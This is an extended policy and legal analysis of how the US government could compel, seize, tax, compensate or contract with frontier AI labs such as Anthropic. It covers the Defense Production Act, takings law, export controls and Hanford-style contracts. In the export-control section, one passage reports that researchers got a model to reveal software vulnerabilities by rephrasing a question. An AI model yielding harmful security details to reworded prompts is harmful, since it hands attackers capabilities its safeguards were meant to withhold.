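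The Pentagon's demand for Claude without the two limits is hard to classify. The government could argue that the demand would change only the terms of sale, not the model. Anthropic could reply that it offers Claude to nobody on those terms, so the government is asking for a new product. Rozenshtein thinks neither side has an easy case, but he says the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

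An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would be harder to defend. Rozenshtein compares it with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. A judge in New York refused to order this, saying Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The government would have a stronger case against a lab, because the Defense Production Act grants a power to compel production, whereas the FBI relied on an old procedural law. But the lab could also argue that the government was forcing it to express values it rejects, and courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech.

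The same distinction applies to demands the Pentagon did not make. Anthropic sells access to its models but keeps the weights, so an order for a copy of Claude's weights would look like an order for a new product, even though the files already exist. Cloud companies, by contrast, already rent data centers to many customers, so the government could use its ordinary priority power to move ahead of other customers. The Act may therefore be more useful for getting compute for a new state lab than for taking control of an existing lab's model.

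A company that willfully disobeys a valid order commits a crime, though the maximum penalty is only a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Rozenshtein expects that a lab would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. He also thinks a credible threat alone could change a company's behavior. The threat against Anthropic did not change its behavior, and Hegseth went ahead and labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

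The House is considering a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority orders only during a declared emergency or disaster. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. The limit would probably not protect a lab for long, because presidents can declare a national emergency on their own authority.

### The June export-control order

Under export controls, the Commerce Department can forbid a company from sending a technology abroad without a license. The controls can also apply inside the United States, because the law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export to that person's country.

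In June 2026 the department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12 Anthropic announced that it was taking both offline, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. The order reportedly came after researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question and took the result to the White House. Anthropic called the problem minor and said rival models could do the same. Roytburg reported that dozens of security executives signed a letter supporting the company, arguing that any model built to write secure code has this ability.

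The export order was much more drastic than the Pentagon's blacklisting, which removed one customer over six months. It cut off every customer of Anthropic's newest products almost overnight. Companies also have little chance of overturning such an order in court, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial review. Anthropic instead sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue its case. The ban did not last, and by November the company was selling an updated version of Fable.

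Export controls can stop a lab from doing something, but they cannot make it hand over a model or train a different one. A strict order could also harm the lab's research by preventing its foreign researchers from working on its models.

### Seizure and the steel mills

Title II of the original Defense Production Act authorized the president to requisition property for national defense. Congress let that title expire in 1953.

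Some narrower laws survive. One from 1948 lets the president order military goods from any plant that can make them, and take over the plant if the owner refuses. But it covers only "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program, which fits artillery shells much better than a model that millions of civilians also use. Agencies can also take land and buildings for public use once Congress has authorized and funded the project, so they would find it easier to take a data center than the lab that rents it. Another law lets the government use any patented invention without permission and leaves the owner to sue for payment, but it would help little with a lab's most valuable methods, which are mostly trade secrets.

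In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. He did not rely on any statute, but claimed that the Constitution gave him this power as president and commander in chief. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

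Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither allowed this seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered letting the government seize plants to prevent strikes but decided against it. Title II was still in force in 1952, but Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met its conditions. They had found its procedure too slow for the emergency.

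Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when acting with Congress's authorization, weaker when Congress has been silent, and weakest when acting against its wishes. A president who seized an AI lab by executive order would probably be in the weakest position, because Congress once granted a general power to requisition property and then let it expire.

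The government would reply that judges should defer to the president on national security, as two judges did in September in the Claude case. But that case was about the Pentagon's own purchases, and Congress had passed a law on exactly that subject. The judges did not have to decide whether a president can take a company.

Even so, *Youngstown* might not protect a lab's weights. Truman held the steel mills for 55 days before the Supreme Court ruled against him and he returned them. In that time a government could copy a lab's weights, and outsiders would struggle to confirm that it had deleted every copy. A court could order the government to return the files and pay damages, but the government would already have had the access it wanted. An illegal seizure would be much less useful to a government that wanted to run the lab for years.

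### An act of Congress

Congress could give the president the missing authority, either by passing a law to acquire particular labs or by creating a general power in advance. It took the second approach in July 2008, when it gave a new regulator broad powers to take control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The regulator took control of both that September. Shareholders kept their shares but lost their say in running the companies.

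The Constitution requires just compensation and also forbids laws that punish named people without a trial. A lab could try to use the second rule against a statute that singled it out, especially if members of Congress had talked about punishing it for its behavior.

Politics would be a bigger obstacle than either rule. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Sanders calls a transfer of shares a tax, which may be an advantage because budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senate rules let members strike parts of a budget bill that have only an incidental effect on revenue or spending, so Sanders's supporters might get the shares but lose the board seats.

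### What happened after earlier seizures

The US government's largest takeover of working companies was of the railroads in the First World War. When the country entered the war in April 1917, the companies first tried to coordinate voluntarily, but they could not cope with the traffic. Government agencies made the problem worse by marking so much freight as urgent that priority meant little. By December, loaded cars were jamming the yards around eastern ports. On December 28, President Wilson took control, using a power that Congress had given him in August 1916.

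The new Railroad Administration ran the lines as one system, pooling cars and terminals and sending freight by the most convenient route regardless of which company owned the track. The worst congestion eased during 1918. Most workers stayed. The government removed the companies' presidents from command that May, but it usually replaced them with experienced railroad managers, often from the same company. The owners kept their shares and received a guaranteed rent. Federal control cost the Treasury more than $1 billion, partly because the government raised wages faster than shipping rates. Congress returned the railroads to their owners on March 1, 1920.

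Much of the improvement came from making competitors share equipment. A government that took over several AI labs could similarly try pooling their chips. But AI researchers are looking for methods that nobody knows yet, while railroad managers already knew how to move freight and officials could count the cars that arrived.

During the Second World War, the US government seized dozens of factories, mines and other businesses, usually because a labor dispute threatened production. These seizures could end very quickly when everyone was willing to go back to work. In June 1941, soldiers took over North American Aviation's strikebound aircraft factory in California. Production resumed within days under the existing managers, and the government gave the plant back in early July.

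Sewell Avery, the chairman of Montgomery Ward, a large retailer and mail-order company, refused to obey a wartime labor board that had ordered him to extend a union contract. In April 1944 soldiers carried him out of his Chicago office. The government left in May after the union won an election, but Avery continued to defy the board. In December the Army took over Ward's stores and warehouses in seven cities.

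A federal judge ruled the second seizure illegal in January 1945, and an appeals court reversed that ruling in June. The Army held the buildings, but Ward's executives kept control of most of the company's money and gave little help, so the Army struggled even to pay the wages the board had ordered. When the Army left in October, Avery had still not accepted the union's terms. An AI lab could be even harder to run against its managers' wishes, since their replacements would have to understand experiments already under way.

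Seizing a workplace does not force anyone to work there. Coal miners went on strike in June 1943 while the government controlled their mines. In May 1946 Truman asked Congress for power to draft striking railroad workers into the Army. The House agreed, but the Senate refused. The Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery and involuntary servitude, would make it very hard to stop researchers from resigning.

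Researchers who stayed could also do only what the order required. A government can order a lab to start a training run and can check that the chips are running, but it would find it much harder to tell whether the team had used its best ideas.

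## How compensation would be measured

Once Congress had authorized a takeover, the dispute would shift to the price. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, which courts measure by what the owner loses rather than by what the government gains. The amount owed therefore depends mostly on what the government takes. Taking all of a lab worth $1 trillion would cost about $1 trillion, but the government might owe nothing for forbidding the lab to train larger models, even if that halved its share price.

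### Market value without the government's own effect

Owners normally get fair market value on the day of the taking. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court explained an exception for value added by the government's own project. The government was building a dam in northern California and needed land to reroute a railroad that the reservoir would flood. A settlement called Boomtown grew up along the new route while the government was planning it. The Court held that landowners who were probably in the project's path could not collect any increase in value that the project had caused after its final authorization in August 1937. Three of them had to repay part of an advance because the jury awarded less than the government had estimated.

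The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to wartime demand in *United States v. Cors* (1949). In March 1942 a man bought a worn-out tugboat from the Coast Guard for $2,875 and spent about $5,700 on repairs. The government requisitioned it that October. A lower court valued it at $15,500, including $5,000 that came from busy wartime harbors and the government's own need for ships. The Supreme Court called the part due to the government's need "hold-up value" and refused to make the government pay it, though a general rise in prices would still count. The lower court had not separated the two, so the Supreme Court set aside the award.

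An AI lab's owners could charge the state for the full value of the lab's business with ordinary customers, but not extra for the Pentagon's urgent need for the model. In practice, lawyers would struggle to determine how much of the lab's share price reflected hopes of a huge government contract.

### Paying for a business or only for its premises

In 1917 the government took 440 acres in Maryland for a weapons testing ground. The owners had used the land to grow and can a special grade of corn, and they could find no suitable land elsewhere. The government paid them $76,000 for the property. They sued for another $100,000 for the loss of their business, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Mitchell v. United States* (1925) because the government had taken only the land, even though this had destroyed the business.

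The result changes when the state keeps a business going. The Army took over an Omaha laundry in November 1942 and washed soldiers' clothes there for more than three years, keeping most of its 180 workers. A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year plus the cost of damaged machinery. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the company could also claim for its customer relationships, to the extent that someone renting the business would have paid for them. The company could not simply reopen elsewhere, because it still owned a plant that the Army would eventually return.

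Rent is the usual measure when the government takes property temporarily. In 1942 it took a year's use of warehouse space that General Motors leased, and the company had to clear out its stock and fixtures. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. General Motors* (1945) that the company was owed the market rent for a short sublet, and that moving costs could be considered in estimating that rent. When the government instead takes all that remains of a lease, as it did from tenants in *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), the Court allows the value of the remaining term minus the rent the tenant would have paid, with nothing for moving costs.

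Losses during government control are harder to assign. The Pewee Coal Company's mine lost $36,128.96 during five months of government control in 1943. The company recovered only $2,241.26, mostly for extra wages that a government board had ordered. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that award 5–4 in 1951, but the majority did not agree on a rule. Four justices thought the government should bear all the losses of a business it runs, while Justice Stanley Reed would have charged it only for losses it caused. The difference between these rules could be worth billions of dollars at a lab that was already losing money before the takeover.

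### Contracts, secrets and patents

Labs rent much of their compute, so they could lose it without the government taking anything from them directly. In the First World War, for example, a company called Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate cheaply, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for 1918. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, and so owed Omnia nothing.

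The next year, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled the other way for Brooks-Scanlon, a company that had ordered a ship. The government had to pay for the contract because it had taken the company's place as buyer and obtained the ship at the old, low price. A lab whose data center the government requisitioned would try to show that it held a lease, which is property, while the government would call the arrangement an ordinary service contract.

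Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that trade secret law is often the only protection for a model's weights, because copyright requires a human author and a mathematical training process produces the weights. The Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be private property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given test data on its pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency, which also used such data to judge competitors' products. The company could claim compensation for data it had submitted while the law promised to keep them secret, but not for data submitted without that promise.

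A government could reduce the compensation it owes by requiring labs to hand over information to get a license, without promising to keep that information secret. Musser warns that some scholars think this would be unconstitutional, because it forces a company to give up property for permission to operate.

Section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code lets the federal government, and contractors acting with its approval, use patented inventions and copyrighted works without the owner's permission. The owner cannot get a court order to stop the use, but can claim "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims. For a patent, this is usually a royalty. The copyright provision could cover a lab's training code if the government already had a copy, but the statute does not require anyone to hand the code over.

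The power can still lower prices. During the 2001 anthrax attacks, officials suggested they might override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer soon agreed to sell the drug to the government for about half the previous price.

Owners may receive no compensation in an emergency. The U.S. Army blew up oil terminals in Manila in December 1941 as Japanese troops entered the city. Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause* reproduces the resulting case, in which the government paid for the fuel and vehicles but refused to pay for the terminals. The Supreme Court upheld that refusal in 1952. Officials might rely on the case if they destroyed a lab's model weights to keep a foreign army or intelligence service from capturing them.

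### Four bills for one imaginary lab

Suppose a listed lab has a market value of $1 trillion and no debt. The lab and all the figures in this example are invented.

If the state takes the whole firm, it owes about $1 trillion. The owners might ask for 30 percent more, since private buyers pay a premium for control. The government could answer that no private buyer could raise that much, so no one would actually have paid a premium. If the government paid two years after taking the lab, 4 percent interest would add about $80 billion.

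The government would pay for a lab with its staff even if the researchers left. Market value is based on what an ordinary buyer would pay, and the owners would argue that departures caused by the government's own takeover should not reduce their compensation. The government could partly answer this by citing *Kimball Laundry*, under which it owes only for value that could pass to a new owner. Some of a lab's value may depend on people whom no buyer could keep.

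A copy of the weights would be much cheaper, because the lab keeps the original. If the government used its copy only for its own work, the lab would mainly lose the fees the government would otherwise have paid, say $5 billion. If the government gave the weights to rival firms, the lab could lose most of what it expected to earn from that model before a better one replaced it, say $150 billion. Good security would be the best protection for taxpayers, because a leak from a government server could raise the lab's claim from the first amount to the second.

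Suppose a government takes over a lab's compute for a year. The lab leases its data centers for $50 billion a year, and the same capacity would now rent for $70 billion. If the government took over the leases, it would pay the landlords their $50 billion and owe the lab the other $20 billion. If the lab also had to stop serving customers, it could cite *Kimball Laundry* and claim what someone would have paid for the right to serve them that year, say $30 billion. This claim would be much weaker if the lab could have rented other machines. If the government instead requisitioned the data centers from their owners and the lab had only a service contract, the lab might get nothing under *Omnia*.

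Finally, the state could forbid the lab to train larger models. If this halved the share price, costing the owners $500 billion, they would probably get no compensation. In 1942 the U.S. government ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that their miners and equipment could help the war effort. The owners sued, but the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the order was not a taking, because the government had never occupied or used the mines.

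The lab would have to show that the ban left its property with no economic use, or win under a looser test in which courts weigh the loss in value, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Owners often lose under that test. In 1915, before the Court had developed it, a Los Angeles brickmaker received no compensation when a city ban cut the value of his land from about $800,000 to $60,000. A training ban that applied to every lab would be easier to defend than one aimed at a single company.

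| What the state does | Owners' loss (invented) | What it would probably owe them | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the whole firm | $1 trillion | $1 trillion, perhaps plus a control premium | *Kimball Laundry* |
| Copies the weights for its own use | $5 billion | $5 billion | *Monsanto* |
| Copies the weights and gives them to rivals | $150 billion | Up to $150 billion | *Monsanto* |
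| Takes over the lab's compute leases for a year | $50 billion | $20 billion to $50 billion | *Petty Motor* and *Kimball Laundry* |
| Requisitions the data centers from their owners | $50 billion | Perhaps nothing, if the lab has only a service contract | *Omnia* |
| Forbids larger training runs | $500 billion | Probably nothing | *Central Eureka* |

The cheapest action for the government can therefore be one of the most expensive for the owners. A government could exploit this by banning larger models, waiting for the shares to halve and then taking the lab for $500 billion.

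### When threats lower the share price

A public threat could have a similar effect without any ban. Let V be what the lab would be worth if nobody expected a takeover, p the chance of one, and C the compensation that investors expect. The market value P should then be roughly:

P = (1 − p) × V + p × C

If V is $1 trillion and investors see a 30 percent chance of a takeover that would pay them only $400 billion, the lab's market value falls to $820 billion. As the takeover becomes certain, p approaches 1 and the market value approaches $400 billion. A court that looked up the price on the last day before the takeover would therefore learn only how much investors had expected it to award.

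The law favors the owners if the threat of a taking lowers the share price. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized in *United States v. Reynolds* (1970) that the prospect of a public project can push prices down as well as up before a taking, and that compensation should reflect neither change. Congress adopted the same principle for federal land purchases that year. No court has applied it to a listed company worth $1 trillion, but the reasoning fits shares at least as well as land, so the owners should get what their shares would have been worth without the threat.

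It would be very hard to work out what the lab would have been worth without the takeover. Suppose its value falls from $1 trillion to $650 billion in six months. A general decline in technology shares accounts for $100 billion of the fall, a new ban on larger models for $150 billion, and fear of a takeover for the other $100 billion. If the ban is a legitimate safety rule, the award should be $750 billion, which adds back only the loss caused by fear of a takeover. If officials imposed the ban to make the lab cheaper, the owners would argue that it was part of the takeover and ask for $900 billion. Courts have sometimes refused to let cities rezone land to buy it for less.

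Experts would try to separate the causes by comparing the lab with similar companies. But most of those would be other labs, and a threat to one lab might scare investors in all of them or send its customers to its rivals. The starting date would also be unclear, because Anthropic's owners could point to Sanders's proposal in early June, Trump's comments a few days later or some later event. Anthropic's shares had not yet begun trading in June, so there was no market price on either of the first two dates.

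The rule also protects only those who still own shares when the government acts. The Supreme Court said in *Danforth v. United States* (1939) that a loss in value from a planned project is not itself a taking. An investor who sold in a panic at a $650 billion valuation would have no claim, and the buyer would collect the award, or no one would receive an award if the government dropped the plan. The government could therefore still save a lot of money if its threats persuaded the owners to settle before a court set the price.

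### Sanders's tax payable in shares

Sanders's bill would give the government half of the AI industry's stock without payment. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time tax on companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts. The tax would cover developers of large models, chipmakers, data centers and advanced robotics firms. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on June 18, the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Sanders would have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January.

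Companies would pay in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury to give the government half of the company, since issuing only 50 would give it a third. In the imaginary $1 trillion lab, the old owners' holdings would fall to $500 billion. If the company later issued stock to staff or investors, it would have to issue the same amount to the government.

The bill also requires new shares in every class. Read literally, this would make Anthropic issue a duplicate of the single share that gives its founders their majority. The government would then have half the votes, enough to block decisions but not to make them alone. Directors the government chose could put goals such as public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit.

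In *Sharing the Algorithm*, law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that Congress can use its taxing power to claim private property without paying market value. They say that new shares dilute the old ones but do not confiscate them. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they add that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. Arguably, a tax could also be collected in stock that trades every day, since such stock is as close to cash as oyster shells.

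They admit this last point is their biggest legal obstacle. Some judges distinguish a tax, which people can pay with interchangeable assets like money, from a demand for one particular thing. Opponents could also call the bill a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that the transfer is a taking whatever Sanders calls it, because otherwise the government could take half of someone's house and call it a tax payable in land. The article stresses that Sanders openly wants control as well as money. It cites a case in which the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord accept a small cable box on the roof. A 2015 case seems closer. The Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for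 the part of their crop it demanded, almost half in one season, even though the growers kept a right to some of the proceeds.

The taking argument seems stronger against this bill. Issuing new shares for nothing moves as much value to the government as seizing half of the old ones, so the point about dilution does little to defend the bill. The bill applies one rule to a whole industry, as taxes usually do, but it gives companies no way to pay in cash, which makes it harder to treat the stock as a substitute for money. Bearer-Friend and Polcz support the bill, although they did not envision a controlling stake in their article. A smaller tax, payable in cash or nonvoting stock, would have a much better chance in court but would not give the government the control that Sanders wants.

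A court that found a taking could block the transfer or make the government pay. Better Than Random's newsletter article *Wind of change* estimated that half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would cost more than $1 trillion. That was reasonable for June, based on valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI, $965 billion for Anthropic and $250 billion for xAI, half of which comes to about $1.03 trillion. By December 4, half of Anthropic alone cost about that much, counting all the shares it had promised.

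Total compensation could be far larger because the tax would reach so many other companies. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, values the shares at $7 trillion. The federal government spends about that much in a year, and it would owe nearly the same amount if the courts treated the whole transfer as a taking.

### Formulas from earlier takeovers

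Governments often set a compensation formula in advance rather than leave everything to the courts. When the US government ran the railroads in the First World War, Congress promised each company an annual payment of up to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. This figure was already in the companies' accounts, so the formula avoided many disputes over what a railroad would rent for.

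Averaging three years of income would work badly for a fast-growing lab. Suppose the imaginary lab had operating income of −$10 billion, −$5 billion and then $45 billion. The average is $10 billion a year, which is 1 percent of the lab's market value and less than a quarter of its income in the final year. The 1918 law let the president agree on a different amount where the average was plainly unfair, and every AI lab would ask for that exception.

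The rescue of the insurer AIG shows how little owners may get if their company was about to fail. In September 2008, the Federal Reserve lent AIG up to $85 billion and demanded almost 80 percent of the company in return. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued for about $40 billion. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal authority to demand the stock, but awarded Starr nothing because the shares would have been worthless if AIG had gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because it belonged to AIG, not its shareholders, and AIG's board had decided not to sue. A lab's shareholders could also find themselves unable to sue if their board accepted the government's terms.

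Britain wrote a similar assumption into law when it nationalized the mortgage bank Northern Rock in February 2008. The bank had survived a run by depositors only because the Bank of England lent it money. Parliament told the independent valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn all its support and would provide no more. The valuer decided that the shares were worth nothing, though they had traded at about 90 pence just before the takeover. Shareholders challenged the assumption in the British courts and then at the European Court of Human Rights, and lost each time.

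That formula would save the government little at a profitable lab with plenty of cash, but it could matter a great deal after a crash, especially for a lab that could pay for its compute only with federal loans or guarantees. Better Than Random reports that OpenAI's finance chief said in November 2025 that the company wanted a federal "backstop" for its chip investments, and quickly withdrew the remark. A lab that accepted such help would borrow more cheaply, but if the government later took it over, a valuer could be told to ignore the guarantee while still counting the debts.

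## Hiring the labs' compute and staff under contract

A government that hires a lab avoids the fight over compensation, because the lab agrees to a price before it starts work. The method of payment determines who covers the extra cost if the work runs over budget. Suppose both sides expect a training run to cost $12 billion, but it costs $16 billion. Under a fixed price of $13 billion, the lab loses $3 billion. Under a contract that pays costs plus a fixed fee of $500 million, the government pays $16.5 billion and the lab still earns its fee. US law forbids setting the fee as a percentage of actual costs, since a contractor could then earn more by spending more.

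Fixed prices suit work whose cost the contractor can predict, such as running a finished model. Nobody can promise that a new training method will work, so a lab would probably refuse a fixed price for developing a frontier model or add a large margin for the risk.

### DuPont's one-dollar contract

In November 1942, the US government asked the chemical company DuPont to make plutonium for an atomic bomb. DuPont was reluctant because it had never worked with nuclear physics or radioactivity, but it signed a preliminary contract that December. Its plant had to make about a pound of plutonium a day, but by September 1943 scientists had made about four-millionths of a pound in total.

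The government, DuPont and the University of Chicago agreed that month on a description of the project, which survives as the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* (1943). The government was buying about 220 square miles at Hanford, in Washington State, and would supply the uranium. DuPont would design, build and run the plant with its own employees. The university, whose scientists had developed the process, had to approve each major technical decision before DuPont acted on it. All three accepted that cost mattered less than speed and safety, and that the plant might not work.

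Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example* (2025) reproduces part of the memoir of General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb program. Groves recalled that no group of insurers could have covered the plant, because nobody knew how large an accident might be or how many years radiation injuries would take to appear. Explaining the risk to enough insurers would also have given away the secret. The government therefore accepted responsibility for all the unusual hazards. It set up a fund for claims short of a catastrophe and let DuPont control it, so the money would stay available for many years.

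DuPont asked for no profit and no patents. Critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War, and it was still sensitive about its image, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The government paid its costs plus a one-dollar fee, included only for legal reasons. After the war, government auditors asked for 33 cents back because the contract had ended early.

DuPont's engineers also saved the project from a serious mistake. The 1943 design had about 1,500 tubes for uranium in each reactor, but the engineers insisted on room for about 500 more. When the first reactor started in September 1944, a by-product of the reaction shut it down within about a day. Loading the extra tubes solved the problem. Officials could not have ordered this precaution because they did not know the reactor would need it.

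DuPont had vowed to leave the bomb business after the war, and General Electric took over Hanford in 1946. The government owned the reactors and patents, so it could change operators without buying anything. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont later agreed to build a plant for hydrogen-bomb materials, again for a dollar.

An AI lab is unlikely to accept a one-dollar fee like DuPont's. DuPont had no plutonium customers to lose, but a lab would be using researchers and chips that could otherwise earn money. The lab would also know far more about the work than DuPont did in 1942, which would help it negotiate.

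### The national laboratories

The wartime contracts grew into a permanent system. The US government now sponsors 41 federally funded research and development centers, each run by a contractor mainly for one agency (Gallo 2026, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*). The Department of Energy sponsors 16 of them, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. In fiscal year 2024, the government funded more than $31 billion of research across the 41 centers.

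Because the contractor employs the staff, many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply. Contracts run for up to five years, and the agency can renew them after a review. Renewal can become routine. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, has operated under the same contract since 1964. The centers can see sensitive government data and other companies' secrets, but they may not use that access to compete for federal research contracts.

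Two of the rules fit an AI lab badly. Before an agency creates a center, it must show that neither the government nor private firms can do the work as effectively. Private firms can train frontier models, so the agency would have to argue that they cannot do it with enough secrecy or government control. A center must also be free of conflicts of interest, and a company that ran the government's project while selling its own models would have an obvious one. The ban on competing does not cover a center's parent company, so a lab could put the government work in a subsidiary and continue its own business. Officials would then have to trust the lab to keep the government work and its own business separate.

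The Department of Energy runs most of its laboratories through management and operating contracts. The department decides what work it needs, and the contractor decides how to do it. The contractor draws money for allowable costs directly from a federal account without sending an invoice, and auditors check the spending afterwards. The Government Accountability Office counted 24 of these contracts in fiscal 2023, with about $36.7 billion committed to them (*Inspector General's Budget Estimates for Audits of Certain Contractors' Costs Need Improvement*, 2025).

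This arrangement suits research because a laboratory can change its experiments without renegotiating its contract. The Department of Energy's *2024 Corporate Overview* (2024) credits the arrangement with keeping the national laboratories strong, although the department is judging its own system.

### What the labs have already agreed to

Around the time of its 2025 agreement with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed similar ones with OpenAI, Google and xAI, also worth up to $200 million each. It did not have to spend the full amount, and it committed only about $2 million when it signed OpenAI's. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies $1 access to their chatbots for office use.

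The labs also work with the national laboratories. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to run one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and Anthropic made Claude available to about 10,000 people at Lawrence Livermore that July. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organizations, including all four labs, for the Genesis Mission, its program for using AI in science. Many of the agreements were only memorandums of understanding, which describe plans without committing anyone to pay.

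The largest deal was a $1 billion partnership for two supercomputers at Oak Ridge, which the chipmaker AMD and the Department of Energy announced in October 2025. The department hosts the machines, the companies involved provide equipment and capital, and both sides share the computing time.

| | DuPont at Hanford | Contractor-run national laboratory | OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
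| Who owns the site and equipment | Government | Government, for the most part | OpenAI and its suppliers |
| Who employs the staff | DuPont | Contractor | OpenAI |
| Who owns the results | Government | Often the contractor, with a free license for the government | OpenAI keeps its models |
| How the government pays | Costs plus $1 | Costs, usually plus a fee | Fixed amounts, up to $200 million |
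| Who pays if costs overrun | Government | Mostly the government | OpenAI |

In most of these deals, the government is a customer for models the labs were going to build anyway. No public agreement gives it the right to start or stop a frontier training run.

### The price of a gigawatt for a year

Companies measure large amounts of compute by the electrical power it draws. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Contracts often count only the IT load, which is the power that reaches the computers, and leave out cooling and other overheads.

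IREN, a company that rents out AI compute, valued its contract with Microsoft at about $9.7 billion over five years for 200 megawatts of IT load. The price includes the use of the chips. TechInformed's *Microsoft signs $9.7 billion IREN deal for Nvidia GB300 capacity* reported that IREN agreed to buy $5.8 billion of chips and other equipment to supply it. The arithmetic is:

$9.7 billion ÷ 5 years ÷ 200 megawatts = $9.7 million per megawatt-year

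$9.7 million × 1,000 = $9.7 billion for one gigawatt for one year

Shorter contracts cost much more. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared prices from several companies' disclosures:

| Contract | Commitment | Price per megawatt-year | One gigawatt for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft with IREN | Five years | $9.7 million | $9.7 billion |
| Nvidia with IREN | Five years | $18.2 million to $18.7 million | $18.2 billion to $18.7 billion |
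| IREN's recent contracts | Three years | More than $20 million | More than $20 billion |
| CoreWeave's short contracts | Three to six months | About $40 million | About $40 billion |

The length of the commitment explains only part of the difference. The companies also signed at different times, for different chips, with customers of different financial strength. CoreWeave does not disclose whether its figure counts only IT load. That matters because dividing by IREN's ratio of total power to IT load, 1.6, would lower Microsoft's $9.7 billion to about $6.1 billion per gigawatt of total power.

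Some headline prices cover much less. EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* reported on December 1 that a frontier developer had leased about 200 megawatts for 18 years for $7.2 billion. That works out to only $2 billion per gigawatt-year, but tenants in such leases usually supply their own chips.

The federal government has good enough credit to get the lower prices. IREN borrowed at about 7 percent to serve Microsoft and at 9 percent to serve customers with weaker credit. But government contracts normally let officials cancel at any time, and Congress usually provides money a year at a time. A supplier that might lose its customer next year would charge closer to the short-term price, unless Congress funded the whole term or guaranteed a large cancellation payment.

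The researchers would cost much less than the chips. If the project employed 500 people at an assumed $3 million each, staff would cost $1.5 billion, bringing the cost with compute at Microsoft's price to $11.2 billion. The law generally limits a fixed fee on research to 15 percent of the estimated cost, so the total would be at most $12.9 billion. With compute at CoreWeave's price, the total would be nearly $48 billion.

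Even the higher total is about 2 percent of Anthropic's net price of $2.46 trillion, but it would be far more than the government spends now. At Microsoft's price, one of the Pentagon's $200 million agreements would pay for a gigawatt of compute for about a week.

### Terms for a frontier model

A contract for a frontier model would first have to reserve compute at named data centers and put the government ahead of the lab's paying customers. The data centers' owners would also need to sign. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute under a deal that runs to May 2029, but either company can end it on 90 days' notice, according to Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal*. A government that hired Anthropic to train a model on those machines could lose access to them if SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, ended the deal.

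Officials would also need the right to start and stop training. They would need regular test results and a definition of training that covers everything the lab does to improve the model after the main run, but they could leave the choice of data and settings to the lab. A gigawatt of computing capacity costs between about $27 million and $110 million a day even when the chips are idle. The government should agree in advance to pay for time lost to a stop, so that a lab that notices a dangerous result doesn't lose money by reporting it.

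The government should receive the weights during training as well as at the end, and store them on machines it controls. If it could use the model only through the lab's servers, it would have paid for something it could not use without the lab's cooperation. Whether the lab also keeps a copy depends largely on price, because a lab that could not sell the model would want to be paid for the lost business.

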